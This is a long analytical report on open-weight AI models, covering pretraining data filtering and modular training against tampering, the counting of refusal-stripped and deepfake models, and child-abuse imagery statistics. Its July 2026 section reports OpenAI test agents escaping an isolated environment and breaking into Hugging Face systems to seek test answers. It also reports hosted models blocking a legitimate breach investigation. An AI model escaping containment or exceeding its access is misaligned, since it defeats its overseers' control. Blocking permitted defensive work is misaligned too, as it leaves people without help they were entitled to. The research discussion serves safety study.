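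The models were also small, fairly weak, and not trained to follow instructions. Filtering doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm, either. When other groups filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

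### What others did with the models and the method

The project released 18 models, most with checkpoints from different points in training. EleutherAI invited people to look for cases where filtering protected less than the experiments suggested.

*Bergson* (2026) used the strongly filtered model to test a software library that estimates which training text gave a model a particular ability. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP documents, and used the library to identify the tokens that did most to improve the model's biology score. They then retrained the model without the most influential 10% of tokens. Its error rose 21 times as much as when they removed 10% at random. Developers could use this information to filter more precisely, though an attacker could use it to choose better text for fine-tuning.

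The most serious challenge came in October 2026, when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested the released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They disputed that the missing text explains the models' resistance to fine-tuning, although their runs had only about 3% as many steps as the longest in the original study. If they are right, a developer who relies on filtering alone gets less protection than *Deep Ignorance* suggested. Nobody appears to have settled the dispute with longer runs. Rosati and colleagues could raise it only because the filtered model and the unfiltered version were both public.

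Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, shows why an unfiltered twin is useful. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Later work found that fine-tuning on those genomes restored some of the risky abilities. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, or therefore how much protection the filtering gave. For that paper, researchers trained protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering to make the comparison possible.

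Other groups adopted filtering and trained their own models to test variations. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the useful knowledge around them.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the unwanted knowledge. They filtered out medical text, a harmless substitute for weapons research. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the combined method. The loss of general ability was small.

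Two million tokens is still only about fifteen novels' worth of text, so this would barely delay a determined attacker. But it is a good example of one group building on another's work. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might protect a model better if they were run during its main training instead of afterwards. By November, Glarou and Jaggi had evidence that this works, at least in small models.

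### Modular training at AE Studio and Anthropic

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers, who need much of the same virology as someone designing a weapon. A developer who wanted one version with that knowledge and one without would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to get several versions from one training run. Most of them worked at AE Studio, a software company that also does safety research, and two worked at Anthropic.

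One method adds small modules to an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Training on everyday text mainly changes the part of the model shared across subjects. The developer can later remove the virology module, which also removes much of the model's specialised knowledge of viruses.

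Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They measured what a model knew about each subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to do equally well ÷ its total training

A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. A perfect method would give 1 for subjects the developer wanted to keep and 0 for those removed. The removed subjects actually score well above 0, because general knowledge of English also helps the model predict the text of virology papers.

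In models with 800 million parameters, removing modules worked about as well as filtering, and the modular method needed only one training run to produce five versions, while filtering needed five. Both methods resisted brief fine-tuning much better than unlearning did. When half of the training text had no subject labels, the modular method did much better than filtering, with an average ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85. Roland and colleagues think that a virology module, once it has begun to specialise, also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. Since no real filter catches everything, the modular method's advantage on unlabelled text could matter more than the training runs it saves.

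Developers of open-weight models could delete the risky modules before publishing the weights and keep the full version for approved customers. The evidence for doing so is still limited. The fine-tuning attacks used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They also warn that it may be impossible to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge when the two overlap heavily. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that let researchers switch off a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The model then did about as well on the books as one retrained without them.

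Roland and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering resists fine-tuning, but they trained all their models from scratch. They used published results and methods from research on open-weight models and didn't need the weights themselves. They developed an idea from that research into something that Anthropic, whose own models are closed, could use.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

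Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. But Glarou and Jaggi found that the fine-tuning needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens in their smallest model to 100,000 in their largest.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small amount of fine-tuning and measured how far it recovered. Glarou and Jaggi used a different subject and measured how much fine-tuning it took to recover completely. Still, a developer would predict different results for filtering in a much larger model depending on which study it followed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has more than twenty times as many parameters as the largest model in any of these experiments.

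Evidence from the leading developers is mixed. Casper and colleagues count an Anthropic experiment as a success for filtering, but they also report that OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot. Developers rarely publish those details, so outsiders can't easily work out why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

Research on how models work internally has the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments on "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. Researchers have measured this closely, but nobody has shown that the measurements apply directly to training large language models. According to the survey, language models do share one broader pattern, in which a model's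 internal workings change before its abilities visibly improve.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many AI safety papers depend on open weights, or measured how heavily they concentrate on a few models. The work on filtering does rely on a small set of tests and models. For example, O'Brien et al., *Bergson*, and Rosati et al. all used WMDP's biology questions and the same family of models. Sharing a test makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in the test can distort all the results at once, as the longest-answer trick might have done.

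The pool of people is also small. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led *Deep Ignorance* and are the first two people credited on the list of open problems. Roland and colleagues thank O'Brien for comments on drafts, and Concordia AI and Z.ai thank Casper. This looks like the core group that, in Weber's account, any open project needs. But some of the agreement in the field therefore comes from people who already work together.

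### What researchers haven't solved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, ranging from choosing the training data to tracking models after release. Some of them follow directly from *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody knows whether a large model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text that passed the filter, or how much a model ignorant of a subject could achieve on a hard task if given a search tool. Researchers also have no standard set of attacks for testing open-weight models, and no practical way to test the thousands of modified copies that people share.

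The list also contains good evidence that independent testing is valuable. Researchers who propose a new safeguard often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other people have tried to break these safeguards, the best have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues accept the stronger results for filtering, but five of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, whose results Rosati and colleagues have now challenged.

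Developers have been slow to use this research, or at least to say that they do. Casper and colleagues reviewed what the makers of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 wrote about safety measures specific to open weights. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, although some of them meant data for later training, which probably gives weaker protection. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of fine-tuning the model for harm. None mentioned training the model to resist such fine-tuning. Developers may have taken measures they didn't report, and several of these models came out before *Deep Ignorance*, so the survey provides little evidence about that project's influence.

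Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was one of the models whose documents mentioned none of these measures. In November 2026 the company published its framework with Concordia AI. The framework covers ways to reduce risk before and during development and after release. This suggests that safety research has reached a developer, but it doesn't show that Z.ai's next model will be safer.

More researchers can make a safeguard cheaper and better understood, but developers decide whether to use it, and they have an economic reason to delay. They can read the research for free, but they have to pay for the filtering and their models may lose some useful abilities, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed. Casper and colleagues also think private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models.

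### How many released models the research needs

EleutherAI's page records 225 downloads in a month for the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, compared with millions for gpt-oss-120b. Yet researchers have learned more from the Deep Ignorance project than from most popular releases about how to make open-weight models resist tampering. The number of users hardly affected this. A few groups with the right skills were enough to make progress, even though nobody repaired the original models.

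The release also carried little risk, because people could already download stronger models of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they had filtered out but published the code, the remaining training data and many checkpoints. With these and the unfiltered twin, other people could find out why the models behaved as they did. Most commercial open-weight releases include none of these materials.

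A small collection of well-documented research models would therefore probably yield most of the safety knowledge that comes from open weights. The collection should include several model families, trained by different groups on different data, because if everyone studied the same model, nobody could tell a general result from a quirk of that model. For example, the case for filtering is stronger because it has worked in models that separate groups trained for biology, medicine and computer security.

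Some research does need a more capable model. Studying how agents deceive people or misuse tools requires a model that follows instructions, and Ye and Cui's work on gpt-oss-20b depended on a model that could reason. This is a reason to have at least one open-weight model near the frontier, and perhaps to replace it as methods change. It is a much weaker reason to release another model of similar ability, which would give researchers little that they couldn't already study. Developers could also meet part of the need by giving researchers access to a model's internals without publishing its weights.

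## Hugging Face's July 2026 breach: open weights for defence and attack

Safety researchers use open weights to learn how to build better models. Security teams can also use them to protect their computers, and criminals can use them to break in. New evidence on both defence and attack appeared in the second half of 2026, beginning with an intrusion at Hugging Face, the company most developers use to distribute their weights.

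### The break-in

The intruders were OpenAI's own models. According to a technical report OpenAI later published, the company was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the tests in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. On July 8, agents running on these models escaped this environment. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of its production systems.

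The agents obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent only simulated the results of cloud commands that could have destroyed something.

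Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the connection on July 21. OpenAI has since conceded that earlier signs could have prompted a quicker response.

### GLM-5.2 and the 17,000 events

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the breach. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts had flagged the intrusion, which left a log of more than 17,000 events, including decoys and many failed attempts. The team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and extract "indicators of compromise", which are traces of an intrusion that defenders can search for.

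The team first tried hosted models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Investigators had to paste in the attacker's real commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, on Hugging Face's own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log within the company.

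"Hours instead of days" is Hugging Face's own estimate, and its disclosure doesn't include GLM-5.2's error rate. The company also has a stake in the subject, since its business depends on open models and it signed the July open letter eight days later. But SaferAI had similar trouble with refusals when it tried to test Opus 4.7, so the account of the blocked requests is easy to believe.

Breached.Company, a site that covers data breaches, writes that four later accounts agree on the forensic details: those from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the software company JFrog, and METR working with the research group Redwood Research. This is encouraging, but OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's longer report, so the agreement isn't a clean test of what GLM-5.2 worked out in the first few days. Analysis of Hugging Face's log also hadn't identified the intruder. OpenAI did that using its own records.

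Auditors at CAISI and SaferAI had both found that GLM-5.2 would help with hacking tasks as long as nothing in the wording sounded malicious. They criticised this behaviour, but it made the model useful to Hugging Face. If Z.ai had corrected it, Hugging Face might have met the same refusals again, or had to remove them during the emergency.

GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the models whose work it was analysing. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading closed models, and the main intruder was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysing a break-in evidently takes less skill than carrying one out, at least for a model that has the full log. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a good reason to keep a competent open-weight model available to defenders, but a much weaker reason to release one as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3.

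People have sometimes read too much into the case. The attack came from a safety test at OpenAI, which had turned off the agents' safeguards. Hugging Face did not yet know this when its first disclosure described an "asymmetry problem", in which the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own team ran into guardrails. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A criminal using the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have faced obstacles that these agents did not.

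### What the next defender gained

Hugging Face's investigation did not change GLM-5.2. Other security teams could still use the model just as well, but they gained nothing from Hugging Face's use of it, so it was non-rival but not anti-rival. Weber's debugging effect would have required Hugging Face to find a fault in GLM-5.2 and Z.ai to repair it, and Hugging Face reported no faults. The hosted models were more likely to improve, because Hugging Face complained to their providers about the refusals.

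Other defenders benefited from what people published. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face advised them to have a capable model that they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident". On July 27 the company followed this with a technical timeline, which was 23 pages long in Forlini's printout. The programmer Simon Willison wrote the next day that the timeline "doubles as a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". He was still waiting for OpenAI's side of the story (Willison, 2026). METR and Redwood Research then investigated on site, without payment.

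JFrog's customers got a more concrete benefit, which was a repaired product. The agents had escaped through previously unknown flaws in JFrog software that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI reported the flaws and JFrog fixed them. Willison found eight credited to OpenAI in the notes for one release. As with curl, there was one official version to repair, and users had good reason to install it. The fixes made them safer even if they didn't know about GLM-5.2.

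Hugging Face published less about how to repeat its analysis. The first disclosure describes the agents that read the log but doesn't include their instructions or code. It mentions extracting indicators of compromise but lists none, and it doesn't specify the hardware the work needed. In the comments, one reader asked how the team had learned to do this. Another asked whether a company without a server full of expensive chips could use a smaller model, and got the reply that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop machines would run GLM-5.2.

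OpenAI was even slower. On July 29, Forlini was still waiting to learn when the company had realised its models were responsible, and whether any models besides the two it had described had taken part. OpenAI later answered both questions in its technical report.

Almost none of what was useful to others depended on open weights. A team with permission to use a hosted model could have written the same timeline and given much the same warnings. Open weights make the method easier to copy exactly, because anyone can download GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, while a hosted model may have changed or may refuse the task. But this would matter much only if Hugging Face published the method in enough detail to copy.

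### Approved access to hosted models

Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals without open weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. A similar scheme could let approved security teams submit attack logs to a hosted model with looser filters. Teams would need to register before a break-in, because there is no time during one, but Hugging Face's advice to vet an open-weight model in advance also requires preparation.

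Approved access would still mean sending the log, which contained credentials, to another company. Contracts or laws may forbid some organisations from sharing such data. A provider might be able to run its model inside the customer's systems, but the ordinary hosted service doesn't do this.

A provider may also have to withdraw the model entirely. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that on June 12, Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak in Fable. The White House responded with export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both Fable and Mythos because complying was too complicated. Fable was evidently available again by mid-July, since Hugging Face tried to use it. A company that had planned to rely on Fable and was breached during the interruption would have needed an alternative.

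Nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 in that way from Hugging Face or anyone else who had downloaded it. This makes a local copy appealing to defenders, but it also means no one can take the model away from a criminal who has a copy.

Approved access would probably meet most of a large company's needs if it registers early. Open weights would then add privacy and a reliable backup, which are worth having but matter less than cutting days to hours. A small organisation may struggle with both options, because it is less likely to win approval or own the hardware.

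Defenders would still be at some disadvantage if they had the same access to models as attackers. In a September issue of *CTO at NCSC Summary*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted the centre's view that defenders "can’t use AI in the same way attackers can". One reason may be that failed actions matter less to attackers. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face log failed, with almost no consequences for the intruder, but a defender whose agents made that many mistakes on live systems could do more damage than the attack.

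### Lambert's position of October 6

In Anthropic's late-September assessment of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues presented the model as the arrival of a danger the company had predicted in April. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and generally favours open models, replied on October 6 that the weights had been public for more than a month and there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the hosting company Donweb.

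He went further, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden new level of risk. In his view, people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction of unprecedented harm, and the evidence was going against it.

His evidence about GLM-5.3 doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, defenders had had almost five months with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that head start led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Maintainers had repaired only a fraction of those Anthropic reported, so the head start helped less than that number suggests. Even so, a leak in April would have given attackers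 the model before defenders had used it at all.

A month is also little time for proof to emerge. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who warned in April that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding bugs. After that, he said, ransomware gangs could find and exploit flaws "without leaving traces for law enforcement to find".

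The Hugging Face case supports Stamos's point about traces. Hugging Face had a full log of the intrusion and a good analysis of it, but on July 16 it could say only that the model was unknown. OpenAI identified the model because the agents had run on its computers. If the same agents had run on downloaded weights in a criminal's own data centre, no developer would have had records to check.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks the greater danger comes from models that attackers run privately. His article *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites reports from CrowdStrike and Google that attackers use AI to write malicious software and scripts during operations. He expects private models to also let attackers find unknown flaws unobserved. He also expects fraudsters to fine-tune open-weight models to carry on long, convincing relationships with their victims. A count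 of software break-ins would not include this fraud, and victims could not tell which model had written the messages.

Some companies already sell access to "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models modified to remove their refusals. Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand discussed these companies, including one that offers a version of DeepSeek, in the October 25 podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. Customers don't need the hardware or skill to modify a model themselves. Some customers may be security teams with the same problem as Hugging Face, so the existence of these services isn't evidence of attacks.

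### The disclosures of October 2026

A run of alarming news that some people called "Black October" came two weeks after Lambert's post. The largest item was two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an outsider take control of the computer behind a site. One had been there for 14 years. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *The Hackening* that someone had come across it in 2024, when people did not consider it significant.

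The best-documented discovery involved a hosted model. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, through OpenAI's programme for open-source software. Another firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes over two months, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the announcement. Wider searching is supposed to help everyone in this way, and here it did so with a closed model used by invited experts.

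The maintainers had planned to keep the flaw secret until they released the fix on October 21, but details came out more than six hours early, and sites including 4chan and the Internet Archive restricted access or went offline. Amazon later reported attacks as early as October 17. Dan Lorenc, whose company shipped its corrected version ahead of schedule, said one of the researchers had told him on the Friday before the release that something was coming. That night his team found the same flaw with a leading AI model and a one-line request. Because a rumour was now enough to help someone find the flaw, each extra person who knew about it made it harder to keep from attackers.

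The Internet Archive also used open-weight models for defence during its recovery. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, wrote that staff used Claude to repair the archive's older versions of PHP and "local models" to run simulated attacks against the repairs. Kahle didn't explain why they used different models for the two tasks, but a hosted model's safeguards might have blocked the simulated attacks, as they had blocked Hugging Face's log analysis in July.

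On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He wrote that he largely stood by his earlier post, "but I’m nervous about it", and acknowledged that he was not a security expert. He regretted the word "fine" because it undersold the expensive and turbulent period he now thought the software industry had to go through. He also gave more credit to AI safety writers who had predicted instability but not collapse.

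Lambert continued to object to the more dramatic warnings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Lambert wrote that by late October the chaos was confined to people who run large digital products, though he allowed that this could change. He saw strained emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, and said open models provide balance between attack and defence.

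The October news showed that AI could find serious flaws faster than the industry could comfortably fix them. But the model OpenAI named was its own, and most of what changed Lambert's mind was not about open weights. The news matters for open weights because, if an open-weight model matches the best closed ones four to seven months later, people with no connection to Calif or Wiz will soon be able to run the same kind of search.

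Epoch AI, a research organisation, had already shown part of this with GLM-5.3. According to Lambert, Epoch used the model to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is closer to a real attack than the ExploitBench tests. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site, and that finding an exploit is one step among several. However, criminals are already good at persuading people to click on links.

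The following table lists the models that these accounts connect with each event.

| Event in 2026 | Model named | Open-weight? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Attack, during a test |
| Hugging Face's investigation, July | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Defence |
| Calif's discovery of a PHP flaw | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Defence |
| Attacks on PHP sites, from October 17 | None | Unknown | Attack |
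| Internet Archive's repairs, October | Claude and unnamed local models | Both, probably | Defence |
| Epoch AI's Firefox experiment | GLM-5.3 | Yes | Test |
| Suspected theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, October | None | Unknown | Attack |

These accounts include no real attack attributed to an open-weight model. Defenders publish which models they used and attackers don't, so this list would look much the same if open weights were already important to criminals. It is fair to conclude that GLM-5.3 did not cause an obvious catastrophe in its first two months, but attackers may have been using it.

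### More flaws and a steady share of attacks

Counting exploited flaws avoids the problem of attribution, because it doesn't require knowing which tools the attackers used. In November, the French technology site Clubic reported VulnCheck figures showing that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by the middle of that month, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%.

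Older data give almost the same share. A September issue of *CTO at NCSC Summary* highlights research that found attackers had exploited 3,769 of 253,912 recorded vulnerabilities, or about 1.5%.

The steady share shows that attackers never use most AI-found flaws. But if VulnCheck's 1.4% held in both years, the number of flaws they did use roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000. Security teams have to deal with that number whatever the share, and each exploited flaw may affect one company or millions.

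Open-weight models may have contributed to the rise, but so may hosted models, better detection, and attackers' use of published flaws to find targets. GLM-5.3's weights were public for less than three months of the year covered, so the model cannot explain most of the trend. A better test would compare how quickly attackers exploited newly published flaws before and after each major open-weight release.

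## Shared modified copies and image models that could not be recalled

Misuse of image models is easier to count than misuse of models for hacking, because people share altered versions on public websites that record downloads, and the harmful pictures themselves appear online. The evidence suggests that Weber's argument also applies to people who want to do harm, since they share their improvements too.

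### The audit of LAION-5B

The nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, an index of billions of links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that generate pictures from text. In September 2023, someone in the field told David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, that a public dataset might contain child sexual abuse material. According to Fortune (2023), the suspicion came from a researcher who had looked at the dataset's keywords.

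Thiel's team could check for abuse images without looking at the pictures. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they mostly used software that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known abuse images. To find images not yet on any list, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, also used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to known ones. The team reported its findings to child protection organisations in the US and Canada. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* lists 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008.

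LAION withdrew the dataset and an older one, LAION-400M, that December, just as the findings came out. It put LAION-5B back online the next year with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported. An outsider had found a serious fault and reported it to people who could act, and the dataset itself was corrected.

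The audit was possible because the training data was public. A developer that keeps its data secret, as most do, may have the same problem, but no outsider could find it by browsing keywords. The case is therefore a good argument for publishing training data, or at least showing it to auditors. It is a much weaker argument for publishing weights, because Thiel didn't need them for the search.

### What the audit could not reach

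Part of the correction did reach old copies of the dataset. LAION-5B holds links to pictures, so once a website deletes a picture, its link stops working in every copy. The Stanford team had reported the pictures' addresses, and removal of the originals was under way when the team announced its findings.

But anyone who had already downloaded the pictures still had them. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts it. Thiel gave advice to people who needed to keep a copy. They had a strong reason to follow it, since possessing such images is a serious crime in many countries, but nobody had a list of them.

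The models that developers had trained on the data were harder to fix, because deleting a link doesn't change existing weights. One of these models was Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to Hendrix (2023), who interviewed Thiel that month. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) mentions that the model still had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face more than a year later. The same person or program can download a model repeatedly, so this isn't a count of users, but it shows that the audit hadn't ended the model's use.

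A cleaned dataset may not produce a safe model either. Another Fortune (2023) story explains that, until the audit, anti-abuse researchers thought image generators produced child abuse images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. The audit showed that some models had also trained on real abuse images. But it found a few thousand of these among billions of images, and a model trained without them could still combine what it had learned from the other two sources. LAION had to remove the abuse images anyway, for the sake of the children in them.

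Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy and share the weights indefinitely. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been a hosted model, its developer could have switched it off for everyone on the day of Thiel's report.

### Versions made to depict real people

People who download an image model can also train it further to depict a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute searched Civitai, a website for sharing image models, for versions tagged "celebrity". They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Most were small add-on files for an existing model, which anyone with a good home computer could make cheaply.

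Some of the "celebrities" were barely known. More than 1,000 versions had tags mentioning Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues also reviewed the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. No description they examined mentioned the person's consent.

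It is harder to say how many of the versions were for making sexual images. Among the "celebrity" versions, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and some descriptions hinted at sexual uses that the tags didn't mention. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons. Their study counts versions, and nobody knows how many images people made with them.

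Progress in open-weight models made the problem worse. Uploads of "celebrity" versions jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December had reached almost 2,400 a month. In the study, 44% of the Flux add-ons uploaded in December depicted identifiable people.

### Child abuse images and the tools behind them

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images and works to remove them. In 2025, its analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse, according to *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images, not counting videos, in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025.

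IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the number of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them. It also says that many more open-source video models became available in 2025.

The IWF doesn't appear to separate open from hosted tools in its totals, but its analysts have seen what offenders recommend to one another, and it describes open-source systems as "the tool of choice" because offenders can run them on their own machines without filters or monitoring. Members of some dark-web forums warn against hosted tools, and a few forums ban anyone who tries to use them, for fear that a company's records could identify people.

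This is good evidence about the most careful offenders, who may differ from the rest. The IWF also found AI-generated abuse images on chatbot services that anyone can visit. The US broadcaster NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) that people have produced such images with popular chatbots despite their safeguards. Hosting a tool doesn't prevent this abuse, but the developer can respond and give evidence to the police.

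Offenders share custom models, training data and advice much as programmers share their work. In December 2025 the IWF examined one forum that offered 202 custom models, some trained to depict identified victims of earlier abuse. Some model-sharing threads on such forums have had tens of thousands of views. Strangers can therefore keep making new pictures of these victims long after the police have dealt with the original abuser.

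### Counting text models without refusals

People also share modified text models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Making one is now cheap and takes little skill. Several groups have tried to count these models on Hugging Face, and their totals differ mainly because they counted different things.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with 1,218 models known to lack safeguards. They mapped links to other models derived from these or trained on the same data, and used the map to predict which others also lacked safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84, and the prediction was right for all of them. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched models' names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". The security company 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), did a similar search, then used GPT-5 to separate newly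 altered models from repackaged copies of existing ones. WYSU quoted Hugging Face's own count of models with one common type of alteration.

| Counted by | Number | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Altered models, and base models that never had refusals |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Collections of files whose labels suggest weakened safeguards |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Newly altered models, January 2024 to early March 2026 |
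| 10a Labs | 8,164 | Compressed copies of altered models, same period |
| WYSU | Over 6,000 | One common type of alteration, May 2026 |

These numbers are all rough. Lin and colleagues report more than 19 million downloads for one model, but it was an ordinary base model from Mistral that many people download to build something of their own. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also covers harmless fiction. 10a Labs did not have people check GPT-5's sorting.

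The growth in altered models is clearer than their total number. In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models of the type WYSU counted, a tenth of the number in May 2026. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 newly altered models a month until November 2025, when a free program that automates the work became popular. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. People also alter new releases quickly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss had already appeared, although OpenAI had delayed the release for extra safety tests.

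The alterations usually make models comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave such requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Small altered models sometimes matched the compliance rates of much larger ones, so a person doesn't need expensive hardware to get a model that rarely refuses.

### How misuse gains from free riders

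Altered models fit Weber's picture of a small skilled core supporting many free riders. The "celebrity" versions on Civitai came from 2,804 people, one of whom had uploaded 975, and averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader. The uploaders kept going even though tips from downloaders totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per version.

Text models show a similar concentration. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, the versions most people can run at home.

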